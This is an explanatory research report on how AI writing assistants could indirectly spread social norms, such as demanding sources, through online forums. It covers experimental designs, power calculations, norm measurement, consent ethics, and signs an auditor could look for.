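Vaccine researchers have long faced the same problem, because vaccinating some people can also protect the unvaccinated. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, traces the idea to Ronald Ross, who in 1916 distinguished events whose frequency depends on how many people they have already affected from events whose frequency does not. Infections are the first kind, and so are rebukes if people learn from each other to rebuke.

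In 2008, Michael Hudgens and Halloran set out how to measure such effects with two-stage randomisation. Researchers first assign whole communities at random to different shares of access, such as none and half. They then choose at random which members of each community get access. Suppose they do this with a large number of forums and find the following percentages of members who rebuke others for unsourced posts:

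| | Members with access | Members without access |
|---|---|---|
| Forums where nobody has the assistant | – | 4% |
| Forums where half the members have it | 12% | 9% |

These figures give three effects:

- direct effect = 12 − 9 = 3 points
- indirect effect = 9 − 4 = 5 points
- total effect = 12 − 4 = 8 points

The direct effect is what access adds for a member of a forum where half the members have it. The indirect effect is the change in a member without access when half of the others get it. The total effect combines the two. A test inside one forum would detect only the direct effect of 3 points.

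Halloran also defines an overall effect, which compares everyone in one kind of community with everyone in the other. The average in the forums with the assistant is 10.5%, so the overall effect is 6.5 points. In a forum of 1,000 members, 65 more people rebuke others, including 25 who never had access to the assistant.

The direct effect in this sense shrinks as members without access catch up, so it can be smaller than the assistant's direct influence. Part of the indirect effect may not come from enforcement, because members without access read posts that the assistant helped to write and may pick up its standards without seeing any rebukes. Reading those posts counts as direct influence. To separate these routes, researchers could randomly choose some of the forums with the assistant and make replies there visible only to the person addressed. If the indirect effect were 5 points with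 public replies and 1 point with private ones, seeing how members reply to each other would account for about 4 of the 5 points.

*Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (Jiang, Imai and Malani, 2020) describes an experiment of this kind outside AI research, a trial of India's national health insurance scheme. The researchers randomly assigned each of 436 villages to have 90%, 70% or 50% of its participating households offered enrolment, then chose those households at random. Neighbours' insurance could affect a household by crowding local hospitals or replacing informal help between families. The trial could compare villages with higher and lower shares, but it had no villages where nobody was offered enrolment.

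A health trial in Honduras is closer to the study of norms. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* explains that the programme tried to change behaviour partly by addressing community norms, so the researchers expected households to influence each other. They randomised in two stages, first assigning each village a share of households to treat and then randomly selecting the households. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) lists similar experiments on cash transfers, school vouchers, job placement and loans. In vaccine research, by contrast, *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* describes two-stage trials as rare.

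Researchers usually analyse these experiments under two assumptions that might fail on a forum. One is that people influence each other only within communities. If members of a forum with the assistant also post on a forum without it, they may raise the rate of rebuking there above 4%, which would make the indirect effect look too small. Researchers could reduce this error by choosing forums that share few members. The other assumption is that only the number of people with access matters. A hint about sources may spread much further if the most active members see it, as happened with well-connected agents in the simulations by Passaro and colleagues. Researchers could test this by randomly choosing the forums where the most active members get access.

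Trying several shares, such as 10%, 25% and 50%, would also be useful. If the norm has a tipping point, the indirect effect may be close to zero at 10% and large at 25%, and an experiment with only one share could easily miss the change. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) provides tests for comparing shares. The basic idea is that if the assistant affected no member without access, each of them would have behaved the same whichever forums got it, so researchers can reshuffle the assignment many times on a computer and see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the one observed.

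Liu and colleagues distinguish between an effect that is zero for every person and one that is zero only on average. The effect on a forum could be zero only on average if some members started rebuking people while others grew tired of it and stopped.

### How many forums would it take?

Members of the same forum tend to resemble each other, so 50 people from one forum provide less information than 50 people from 50 forums. A standard calculation takes this into account. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. For an effect of *d* standard deviations, they need this many people in each arm of the experiment, meaning each group of forums with the same share of access:

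- people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² × [1 + (people per forum − 1) × correlation]

The correlation measures how alike members of the same forum are, from 0 if they are no more alike than members of different forums to 1 if they are identical. Tey and colleagues found a gap in ratings with an effect size of 0.24 after people chatted with a supposed AI. To detect an effect of that size, researchers would need about 272 people per arm if the correlation were 0. With 50 people per forum and a correlation of 0.05, the term in square brackets is 3.45, which raises the number to about 940 people, or 19 forums, per arm. The table shows how many forums each arm needs under other assumptions.

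| Size of effect (*d*) | Correlation of 0.05 | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 19 | 59 |
| 0.12 | 76 | 236 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many forums. Tey and colleagues measured people who had dealt with a supposed AI themselves, and an effect that reaches others second-hand may well be weaker. Studying more people in each forum hardly helps. Even with 500 people per forum, detecting an effect of 0.24 would require 15 forums per arm.

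The true correlation may also be higher than 0.05. Norms make members of a group behave alike, and if a norm takes hold in some forums but not others, the members of each forum will be very similar to each other. Researchers could measure the correlation in old posts before the experiment, but it might rise during it if the norm took hold.

The choice of shares also affects the experiment's cost. To measure the indirect effect, researchers need 50 people without access in each forum, and such people are scarce if nearly everyone gets the assistant. The Indian villages with a 90% share had about 19 participating households on average, so only about two per village received no offer. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) describes a design that treats two-thirds of the members in half the groups and one-third in the other half, so that every group contains a good number of treated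 and untreated people. But an experiment with only these two shares would again have no completely untreated communities.

It may be cheaper to extend trials that randomise individuals. Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a trial, planned for 2026, that follows people over several months to see how prolonged use of language models changes what they expect of others and how they treat them. Such a trial measures direct influence. To measure indirect influence, the researchers could also survey a few friends or colleagues of each participant, and compare those of people assigned to use AI with those of people assigned not to. The sample would have to be large, because a change in one friend's behaviour affects a person much less than a change in the behaviour of half a forum's members.

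### Measuring the norm and the will to enforce it

Besides counting rebukes, researchers need to measure what members think the group approves of. Krupka and Weber (2008) introduced a task for this in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*. They asked 115 people in Pittsburgh to read about somebody dividing money and to rate each possible choice on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Participants could earn money by giving the most common answer, which rewarded them for reporting what they thought others would say, even if they disagreed. The scale had no neutral option because participants might have tried to match each other by all choosing it.

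Krupka and Weber checked whether the ratings predicted behaviour. In one version of the dictator game, the person deciding has $10 and can give some away. In another, both people start with $5, and the person deciding can give money or take it. The possible outcomes are identical, but taking may seem worse than failing to give. The ratings correctly predicted how a separate group's behaviour would differ between the two versions. In the published article, Krupka and Weber (2013) estimated that people would give up roughly $5 to do something socially appropriate instead of something inappropriate.

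Forum members could rate several responses to an unsourced post, such as ignoring it, politely asking for a source and rebuking the author in public. Their ratings would show whether they think other members expect posts to have sources and expect people to demand missing ones. Researchers should pay members for ratings that match those of others on the same forum, since different groups can have different norms. They would then compare members who lack the assistant on forums where others have it with members of forums where nobody has it.

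The task seems fairly reliable. *On the robustness of social norm elicitation* (König-Kersting, 2025) reports two experiments with more than 1,200 people, whose answers did not depend on how prominently the instructions mentioned the reward for matching. But *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms* (2020) found the task robust only where people have clear expectations about what is appropriate. Otherwise they may match their answers some other way, such as by choosing whichever option stands out. This is a drawback for studying a norm that is still forming, when members have not yet agreed on what is appropriate.

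Researchers have already used the task in studies of AI. Mutzner and colleagues based their measure of appropriate contributions on it, and *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used it to study what people consider appropriate when a language model makes decisions on someone's behalf. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025) review this and other methods of measuring norms and provide ready-made scripts. These methods require only existing technology and participants who have never used the AI system in question.

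A third-party punishment game can measure whether people from forums with the assistant are willing to enforce the sourcing norm. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) uses a version, adapted from Jordan and colleagues, in which an onlooker watches a player refuse to share any of $10 and can spend $2 to make that player lose $6. Researchers could replace the selfish act with an unsourced post and let onlookers choose between saying nothing, politely asking for a source, rebuking the author and paying to have the author fined. They should also run the game with an ordinary selfish act as a comparison. If people from forums with the assistant punish selfishness more as well, they have become stricter in general, and the sourcing rule is not the explanation.

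Cross and colleagues played the game with simulated participants, each run by the language model GPT-4o. At first, every agent punished. After the researchers gave the agents different personalities and prompted them to consider what their partners were like, the agents trusted punishers more, as people do. Simulations like these could help researchers find confusing instructions before they pay real participants. They would be a poor substitute for the experiment, because it is meant to measure how people treat a rule that came from a language model, and another language model may accept such a rule more readily than people do.

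### Following a rule after the AI has gone

A field trial like the one above leaves the assistant in place, so it cannot show whether members would keep enforcing the rule without it. In a laboratory, researchers can remove the AI and then replace the people who used it. No experiment appears to have done this with a norm while measuring punishment, but earlier work suggests how to design one.

Researchers would first need a harmless rule that nobody has any other reason to follow. Suppose groups of eight people sort coloured tiles for pay, and the order makes no difference to their earnings. In half the groups, chosen at random, an AI assistant tells four members that the blue tile goes first. In the other half, it tells four members that the red tile goes first. Researchers can use the rule as a tracer, like the made-up word "bungo" that Hiniker and colleagues taught to children. If the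 first half mostly enforce blue and the second half mostly enforce red, a natural liking for one colour cannot explain the difference.

The most similar existing experiment, reported in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), tested a strategy that benefited the players who adopted it. Its 1,155 human participants played a game in which the best strategy was to accept early losses in return for larger gains later. There were 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the first eight players were machines that had learned the best strategy. Players in later generations chose somebody from the previous generation to learn from, knowing that some might be machines but not which ones.

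In 9 of the 15 populations that began with machines, people were still using the strategy in the final generation, after the machines had gone. In the 15 that began without machines, only one person out of 600 discovered it, and four others learned it from that person. This is good evidence that people can pass on what they learn from a machine to others who never encountered it. But players saw each other's scores, and 87% chose to learn from the highest scorer available. An arbitrary rule about tiles would not have the advantage of raising scores. In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell planted a false belief in small groups, replaced the members one by one, and concluded that social influence alone could not keep an arbitrary tradition going. Punishment might keep one going for longer, and the tile experiment would test this.

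Members of the tile groups therefore need a way to correct each other, and it should be cheap. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) studied how punishing itself passes from one generation to the next. Groups of ten students contributed money to a common fund, and each student who chose to punish took 10 cents from everyone who had contributed too little. Each generation influenced the next through written advice or returning members. When punishing cost one cent, it declined over several generations and then recovered until four or five of the ten students were punishing. This happened in all four series of groups, although one ended before the recovery had clearly levelled off. When punishing cost two or five cents, it ended at a low level.

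In some of Baum and Richerson's series, punishing declined at first despite strong initial advice to punish, so a short tile experiment might stop too early and miss a recovery. Newcomers punished no more often when one returning student called for punishment than when nobody did, but two such students raised the rate from 14% to 38%. Giving the rule to four of the eight members is therefore safer than giving it to one. However, the students were punishing people who cost the group money, and they may have been less willing to pay to defend the order of some tiles.

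After several rounds, the researchers would remove the AI and replace members one at a time, starting with the four who had used it. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* contrasts such replacement designs with chains in which each person learns from a single predecessor without meeting them. Replacement is better for studying norms because newcomers work alongside several experienced members, who can correct them. Anyone who joins after all four users have left can learn the rule only from other people. At fixed points, a member secretly working for the researchers would break the rule, and the researchers would record who objects and who pays to punish. If a newcomer who never met an AI user punishes a breach, the influence has passed from the AI's users through other members to the newcomer.

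Two control conditions would help researchers interpret the result. In the first, a person introduces the same rule in the same words. In the second, nobody introduces a rule, since groups may invent their own. Researchers could compare the AI groups with the groups given no rule to see whether the AI's influence lasted, and with the human-source groups to see whether it mattered that the source was an AI. Brinkmann and colleagues had no groups in which a person introduced the strategy, so their experiment can't show whether people would have kept it equally well if they had learned it from a human expert.

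The human-source control is particularly important because rules can harden as people pass them on, whoever began them. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) told participants about imaginary creatures called Glerks, for whom purple berries were poisonous. Each participant wrote down what a Glerk parent would tell a child, and somebody in the next generation read it. Over four generations, the explanations tended to drop out, leaving instructions such as "Don't eat the purple berries". On a six-point scale, average agreement that such actions were forbidden rose from 3.48 to 4.32, and average agreement that Glerks were punished for them rose from 3.21 to 3.82. The participants were judging a story and never punished anybody. Still, if an AI's mild suggestion became a strict rule after a few replacements, researchers could attribute the strictness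 to the AI only after checking whether a person's suggestion hardened just as much.

Each group would need 16 people, eight original members and eight replacements, plus the one who breaks the rule. Fifteen groups in each of the three conditions would take 720 people, not counting the rule-breakers. That is fewer than Brinkmann and colleagues recruited, and would probably be enough to detect a difference as large as theirs. Finding out whether an AI is a better or worse source than a person could take far more groups. If newcomers still enforced the rule in 60% of the AI groups and 40% of the human-source groups, researchers would need about 95 groups per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

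If the researchers recorded every step, a negative result could still show where the chain broke. The original users might ignore the rule, follow it without correcting anyone, or correct others who then comply but never correct anyone themselves. A positive result would show that the whole chain is possible among paid strangers over an hour or two, but not how often it happens on real forums.

### Staggered releases and outages

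Companies sometimes create useful comparisons without planning to. Suppose the writing assistant reaches one group of forums in March and another in September. Between those dates, the share of members without access who rebuke others rises from 4% to 9% in the first group and from 4% to 5% in the second, where nobody has the assistant yet. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the indirect effect is 4 percentage points.

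That condition may not hold, because companies have reasons to start with some communities rather than others. If users of the March forums already cared more about sources, rebuking might have increased faster there anyway. Researchers can check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate before March, but a company could avoid the problem by choosing at random which forums go first.

Vaccine researchers used a random delay during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Halloran describes a trial in Guinea and Sierra Leone that listed each confirmed patient's contacts and those people's contacts. It randomly assigned each of these clusters to vaccination either immediately or after 21 days. From ten days after assignment, nobody vaccinated in the immediate clusters developed the disease, compared with 16 people in the delayed clusters. The trial measured how well the vaccine protected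 people, but researchers could use the same kind of random delay to measure indirect effects. A software company would need a longer delay, because a norm may take months to spread and the comparison ends once the second group gets the feature.

Researchers could also study outages and bans, which take an AI system away. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. Researchers could compare Italian-language online communities with similar ones in other languages before, during and after the block. Some Italians could get around the block, which would make its effects look smaller.

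Interrupting an assistant's service measures its direct influence better than its indirect influence. If users stop asking for sources as soon as the assistant goes offline and start again when it returns, they probably depended on its reminders. But a norm can outlast its source, so if members kept rebuking each other during the outage, that would be little evidence of indirect influence unless researchers also knew what happened when the assistant arrived. An outage of a few hours is also too short for members to change their expectations of each other. When a company withdraws a tool from everyone at once, as LinkedIn did with its tool for improving posts, researchers have no comparison group.

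### People who never agreed to take part

Participants in the tile experiment can all give consent. Revealing the full purpose in advance would spoil the result, but the researchers could describe the task, let people leave at any time, and explain afterwards where the rule came from.

A field experiment is more difficult because its purpose is to measure effects on people who did not enrol. In the two-stage example, half of each forum's members might agree to try the assistant, but the other half would receive more rebukes and start giving more themselves. A moderator can agree to let the forum take part but can't consent for every member. Asking each member would respect their wishes but also tell them what to watch for, and those who refused would still read the same threads.

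In 2025, moderators of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there to study persuasion. The moderators and Reddit objected. An experiment on norms could do more lasting harm than one on persuasion, because members who never saw an AI-written comment might be rebuked by people they know.

How hard an experiment is to justify ethically depends on what the researchers change. If a company already plans to release a feature, randomising the order in which forums receive it adds little risk. Planting a new rule is harder to justify, even if the rule seems trivial, because newcomers who keep getting told off may leave. Researchers who did plant one could announce the study on the forum without naming the rule, let members exclude their posts from the data, and stop if complaints or departures rose above a limit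 set in advance.

Stopping might not undo the effect, however, if the norm had already passed its tipping point. The researchers would need a plan to reverse the change, such as telling the whole forum that the rule came from an experiment and that nobody has to follow it. Nobody knows how well such an announcement would work, so it would make sense to test it in the laboratory groups first.

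## What could an auditor look for without running an experiment?

An auditor who can't choose which forums get the assistant can still read old posts, survey members and look up when the company released each version. Six patterns in these records might be signs that AI is indirectly influencing a norm. All six also have ordinary causes, and researchers have tested most of them only in part, if at all.

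### More rebukes for fewer breaches

Suppose 500 of every 1,000 posts on the forum lack a source, and 10 of those 500 draw a rebuke. A year later, 450 of every 1,000 lack a source, and 45 of those draw a rebuke. The rebuke rate has risen from 2% to 10%, so members have apparently become less tolerant of unsourced posts. Indirect influence could produce this pattern, because the assistant's users would start rebuking people, and others would join in, before most posters had changed their habits.

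The same pattern appeared on Reddit before ChatGPT existed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) estimated how many comments in 97 popular communities broke widely shared norms, such as those against bigotry and personal attacks. Between 2016–17 and December 2020, breaches fell from about 6.4% to 4.4% of comments, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap. The share of breaches that moderators removed rose from 4.9% to 10.5%, so removals rose from about 31 to 47 per 10,000 comments even as breaches fell. The study counted removals by moderators, not rebukes by members, and automatic filters may explain part of the increase.

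People may also become stricter because breaches have become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that when unethical requests became less common, participants began to see innocuous requests as unethical. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports a similar but small effect on what people count as a symptom. But according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people searching for something rare usually become less inclined to report it, and the direction of the effect can depend on whether they learn if their answers were right.

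Rebukes are hard to count because online groups often sanction people with downvotes, oblique replies or silence, according to research cited in *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026). In the paper's simulated group chats, AI characters sanctioned a newcomer for breaking an unstated norm, each in an assigned way. An AI judge noticed some sanction in over 99% of episodes with a breach, but it named the assigned type in only 71.6%. If forum members switched from downvoting unsourced posts to commenting on them, a count of written rebukes would rise even if no one had become stricter.

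An auditor should also check whether moderators wrote the rule down before the rebukes increased. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) shows that this is feasible on a large scale, with a public dataset that tracks 67,545 rules in 5,225 communities over more than five years.

### Members who misjudge each other

An auditor could run an anonymous survey asking members whether they think posts need sources and what share of other members they think would agree. If 30% privately support the rule but members guess 70% on average, the gap is 40 percentage points. Enforcement can cause such a gap by making the rule look more popular than it is.

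A gap on its own is weak evidence of AI influence. *Misperceptions About Others* (Yang and Bursztyn, 2022) reviewed studies of 434 perceptions of other people, with more than a million observations, and found that people widely misjudge each other, especially members of other groups. The usual size of the gap may also depend on the community. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which misperceptions form and change differently in cultures with strict norms than in those with flexible ones.

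The best comparison is therefore the forum's own earlier gap between private and perceived opinion. A rise from 10 points to 40 after the assistant arrived would be more informative than a 40-point gap with no earlier measurement. But there might be no gap if the assistant's users had really persuaded the others that sources matter. No study appears to have tested whether AI influence widens this gap.

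### Shared systems and release dates

If the same assistant gives the same hint on many forums, those forums may develop similar norms even though they share no members. An auditor could compare pairs of unconnected forums that use the same assistant with pairs that use different assistants or none. Forums may also become alike because they attract similar people, follow the same platform's rules or react to the same news.

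*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* reports the closest existing test, which looks at word use. The linguist Tom Juzek gave a version of GPT-4.1 the first halves of news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its endings with the journalists'. In 100,000 English examples, "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. The model overused verbs with this meaning in 24 of the 34 languages. Juzek then checked how often each language's 20 most overused words appeared in real news. From 2020–21 to 2023–24, they became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average rise of 15%, while comparison words became 4.5% less common.

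This is good evidence that AI can push separate communities in the same direction. But newsrooms are not fully separate, since they translate each other's articles and use the same news agencies. Some of the text may also have come straight from a chatbot. The study does not cover what journalists think other journalists ought to write.

Another possible sign is a norm that shifts soon after a new version of the assistant is released. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used a staggered release on the petition site Change.org. In 2023, the United States, Britain and Canada got full access to an AI writing tool eleven weeks before Australia did. Access lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, from 110, and made petitions 23% more similar to each other. The style of petitions also changed abruptly during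 an earlier trial period, as the company tried different instructions for the model.

When an AI system writes text, as it did for more than half of the petitions whose authors had access to it, the text can closely follow changes in the system. A change that spreads through enforcement would come later and more gradually. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, predicts that sudden changes in models will sometimes lead to delayed changes in human language, but doesn't say how long the delay should be. Without a specified delay, an auditor can easily find a match by accident. If a company releases a new version every three months, every change on a forum follows some release by less than three months. Before looking at the posts, an auditor should write down which release they expect to affect them, in what direction and how soon.

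### Too much agreement

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously monitor live traffic for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. Suppose that in an ordinary week, one in ten active members complains about missing sources. If 20 members act independently, the chance that eight or more complain in the same week is about 1 in 2,400. An auditor who checked 50 topics every week for a year would still expect to see such agreement about once by chance.

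Forum members aren't independent, because they read each other's posts, and one widely read complaint can prompt seven more. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that real grassroots campaigns also come in bursts, and that operators could train AI agents to imitate them. Norms that spread through enforcement add to the difficulty because they make people agree more than they otherwise would. The sign is most useful for catching planted accounts early, before real members have joined in.

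Members' suspicions about which accounts are AI are poor evidence. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 786 people worked on tasks by text chat in groups of three, some of which included undisclosed AI agents. Participants identified 31.7% of their AI teammates as AI, but also 27.6% of their human ones. At these rates, members of a forum with 100 AI accounts and 900 people would correctly report about 32 AI accounts and wrongly report about 248 people. In the study, software could tell AI agents from people very accurately using the conversations, but it might do less well against an operator trying to evade it.

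A detector could also flag the writing assistant's 100 users, because the same system helps them all write. Their posts would not be independent, but it would be a mistake to conclude that somebody had coordinated them.

### ChatGPT's favourite words in conversation

Researchers have studied AI's characteristic wording far more than any other sign. They prefer to look for it in speech, because a chatbot may have written any recent text. For example, *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) estimates that by 2026, more than 15% of motions in the UK parliament and 9% in Sweden's contained at least one AI-generated paragraph. Geng, Chen and colleagues found in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* that words such as "significant" had become more common in both machine learning papers and conference presentations, but the speakers may have used AI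 to prepare their talks.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest study of spontaneous speech, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, and have since extended it to April 2026. They collected 1.4 million English podcast episodes and kept the 824,634 that were conversations and sounded unscripted, about 737,000 hours in total.

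To find out which words ChatGPT favours, the researchers had GPT models edit abstracts, emails, essays and other human-written texts, and gave a high score to words that appeared much more often after editing. They then estimated how often podcasters would have said each word if ChatGPT had never come out, using a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of words that the models neither favour nor avoid. They chose each mix so that its use matched the word's use over time before ChatGPT's release. The estimated effect is the difference between the word's use and the mix's use after the release.

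The table shows how much more or less often "delve" appeared than this method predicted.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The early rise in "delve" is clearest in science and technology, where the plausible range is 22% to 63%. In sports podcasts, the word became slightly less common. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common than predicted (13 clearly) and eight became less common (two clearly). Some, such as "boast" and "meticulous", have stayed popular.

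Researchers still disagree about the cause. Juzek, who also worked on the smaller podcast study by Anderson and colleagues, says in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* that "causality is really hard to show". He and the linguist Karolina Rudnicka think AI is probably speeding up changes that were already under way.

Yakura and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty. They scored words by how models edit older texts, so a word could not get onto their list by becoming fashionable after 2022, as it could in Anderson and colleagues' study. Their synthetic control accounts for earlier trends. When they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out at various earlier dates, the most favoured words showed no similar acceleration. If AI sped up an existing trend, that would still be an effect of AI.

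The study makes a strong case that ChatGPT changed how some people talk, but the software that picked out unscripted speech was right only about 90% of the time, so some speakers may have been reading AI-written text. ChatGPT may also have affected the comparison words. The study doesn't show whether a podcaster picked up "delve" from a chatbot, an AI-edited article or another person, so it does not separate direct from indirect influence. The researchers also simulated a population in which a source with many connections spread its preferred word to people who had no direct contact with it, but the simulation shows only that such spread is possible.

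They also ran an experiment with 496 people, which shows direct influence more clearly. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud for an imaginary future player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment ended after one session, so it is unclear how long the habit lasts.

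AI also seems to have affected relatively few words. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that AI has changed the use of just over a thousand words in scientific papers, out of tens of millions of distinct words in its data. The change was strongest in computer science and almost absent in mathematics.

### Borrowed words are not borrowed norms

A podcaster can say "delve" instead of "explore" without believing that other people say it or ought to. Bicchieri's definition of a norm requires such beliefs, and word counts don't measure them. In Yakura and colleagues' experiment, most people were unaware of the pattern they had picked up, so they would have had little reason to correct anyone for saying "cup".

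Anderson and colleagues suggest that political or social beliefs could "seep in" from AI in the same way as words. This is a conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt that beliefs spread along with words. People can repeat a word without thinking about it, but they often have their own views on political questions. In the tangram experiment, agents' influence on wording was a poor predictor of their influence on ideas. A person could also borrow a chatbot's vocabulary to argue against its advice.

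The absence of AI wording is just as inconclusive. A member who learns the sourcing rule from the assistant may enforce it by writing "source?", as people did long before chatbots. After the rule has passed through five members, each has probably put it in their own words.

The decline of "delve" may be better evidence of a norm than its rise. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI. People who dropped it for fear of sounding like a chatbot were responding to the disapproval they expected from others. But Han points out that newer GPT models stopped favouring the word at about the same time, so the podcast data can't show which change mattered more. There is some separate evidence of avoidance. According to Reuters Institute, when Juzek and a colleague asked people to choose between texts, participants generally preferred those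 with AI-favoured words, but not those with "delve". If a norm against "delve" did develop, people were enforcing it in reaction to AI rather than having learned it from AI.

Wording would be better evidence if it were distinctive and appeared in the rebukes. Suppose the assistant had its own term for an unsourced post, such as "unanchored". If members who had never used the assistant began telling others not to leave their posts "unanchored", an auditor could use the term to trace the rule's spread. The auditor would still need to check that members weren't copying the term from posts the assistant had helped to write.

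### Most alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate sign can be wrong most of the time if few forums are affected. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 forums, and AI has steered the norms of 20 of them. A sign correctly flags 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980:

- true alarms = 0.80 × 20 = 16
- false alarms = 0.05 × 980 = 49
- share of alarms that are correct = 16 ÷ (16 + 49) = about 25%

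The auditor could then check the 65 flagged forums for another sign with the same error rates. If the two signs' errors are independent, the second will flag 80% of the 16 steered forums, or about 13, and 5% of the other 49, or about 2.5. About 84% of the forums with both signs will be steered. But the auditor will miss about seven of the 20 steered forums instead of four.

The improvement depends on the two signs being independent. An embarrassing hoax could make members rebuke each other more and also make them overestimate support for sourcing. If such events cause the second sign to appear on half of the 49 wrongly flagged forums, about 25 false alarms will remain, and only 34% of the forums with both signs will be steered. It is therefore better to combine signs that have different ordinary causes. A hoax might increase rebukes on many forums, but there is no obvious reason it would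 affect only those that use a particular assistant.

The results also depend on how common steering is, which nobody knows. If AI had steered only two of the 1,000 forums, about 3% of alarms based on one sign would be correct, compared with about a third of alarms based on two independent signs.

No one knows the signs' real error rates either. An auditor could estimate a sign's rate of false alarms by applying it to records from before ChatGPT's release, when any alarm about chatbots would have been false. The Reddit communities with fewer breaches and more removals would count as one such alarm. Estimating how many steered forums a sign detects is harder, because it requires forums that AI is known to have steered. Experiments could provide such forums by giving an AI assistant to some forums chosen at random.

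### Signs that fade

Most of these signs are easiest to see while a norm is changing. The table shows what will probably happen to each sign once the norm settles, and what an auditor would need to have recorded before then.

| Sign | After the norm has settled | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rebukes rise faster than breaches | Both become rare | Breaches and rebukes, including deleted posts |
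| Members misjudge each other's views | The gap closes if members come to agree with the rule | Anonymous surveys of members' own views and their guesses about others |
| Unconnected forums become alike | The similarity may last, but forums without the assistant may adopt the norm too | Which forums used which system, and which members they shared |
| Changes follow releases | New versions have little left to change | Release dates and each version's instructions |
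| Too many accounts agree | The sign disappears if an operator withdraws the accounts | Times of posts and account histories |
| People use the AI's wording | Words fade as people avoid them or models change | Unscripted conversations and each version's favourite words |

An auditor can recover some of this later, because old posts often survive. Yakura and colleagues could study podcasts from years before ChatGPT because the recordings still existed. Deleted material is harder to recover. Park and colleagues trained their software on comments that moderators had removed, which was possible only because earlier researchers had saved comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones were gone.

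Beliefs leave even less of a record. Once nearly everyone on the forum cites sources, members may sincerely say that they always thought posts needed them. If nobody asked them earlier, an auditor can't tell whether they once disliked the rule or overestimated its support. Surveys are therefore the most urgent part of a baseline. They should begin well before the assistant arrives and be repeated regularly, because a single survey can't show whether opinion was already changing.

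An auditor also has to use the same method of measurement throughout. Yakura and colleagues noticed that "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's transcripts around May 2020. They suspected that YouTube had changed its transcription software, so they transcribed all the podcasts themselves with a single program. An auditor who used one AI system to count rebukes before the assistant's release and a newer one afterwards could similarly mistake a change in software for a change in people's behavior.

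Nobody can know in advance which norms an assistant will affect, so a baseline should cover many, from citing sources to greeting newcomers. Norms that the assistant turns out not to mention can then serve as a comparison. Where people already use an assistant, an auditor can no longer get a baseline without AI, but can still record the current norms before the next version changes its advice.

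## Who could carry out such checks, and when should they act?

An auditor would need help from several organisations to record a forum's norms before the assistant's next version comes out. The company that makes the assistant knows who uses it and when each version came out. The platform that hosts the forum has the posts and the rebukes. Neither knows what members think others expect of them, which researchers can find out only by asking them.

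### No single organisation sees the whole chain

| Who | What they can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Who uses the assistant, what it suggests, and each version's release date and instructions | What users say to each other without its help |
| Platform | Posts, replies, votes and deletions by all 1,000 members | Who uses an outside assistant, and what members believe |
| Researchers | The beliefs of members who agree to answer questions | Usage records and deleted posts, unless a company shares them |

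A company that runs both a platform and an AI system has two of these three kinds of evidence. X has its users' posts and Grok's records, and LinkedIn had both while it offered its tool for improving posts. Such a company could study whether people start rebuking others after using its AI, and whether the people they rebuke go on to rebuke others. But it would be checking its own product, and it would still have to ask people about their beliefs.

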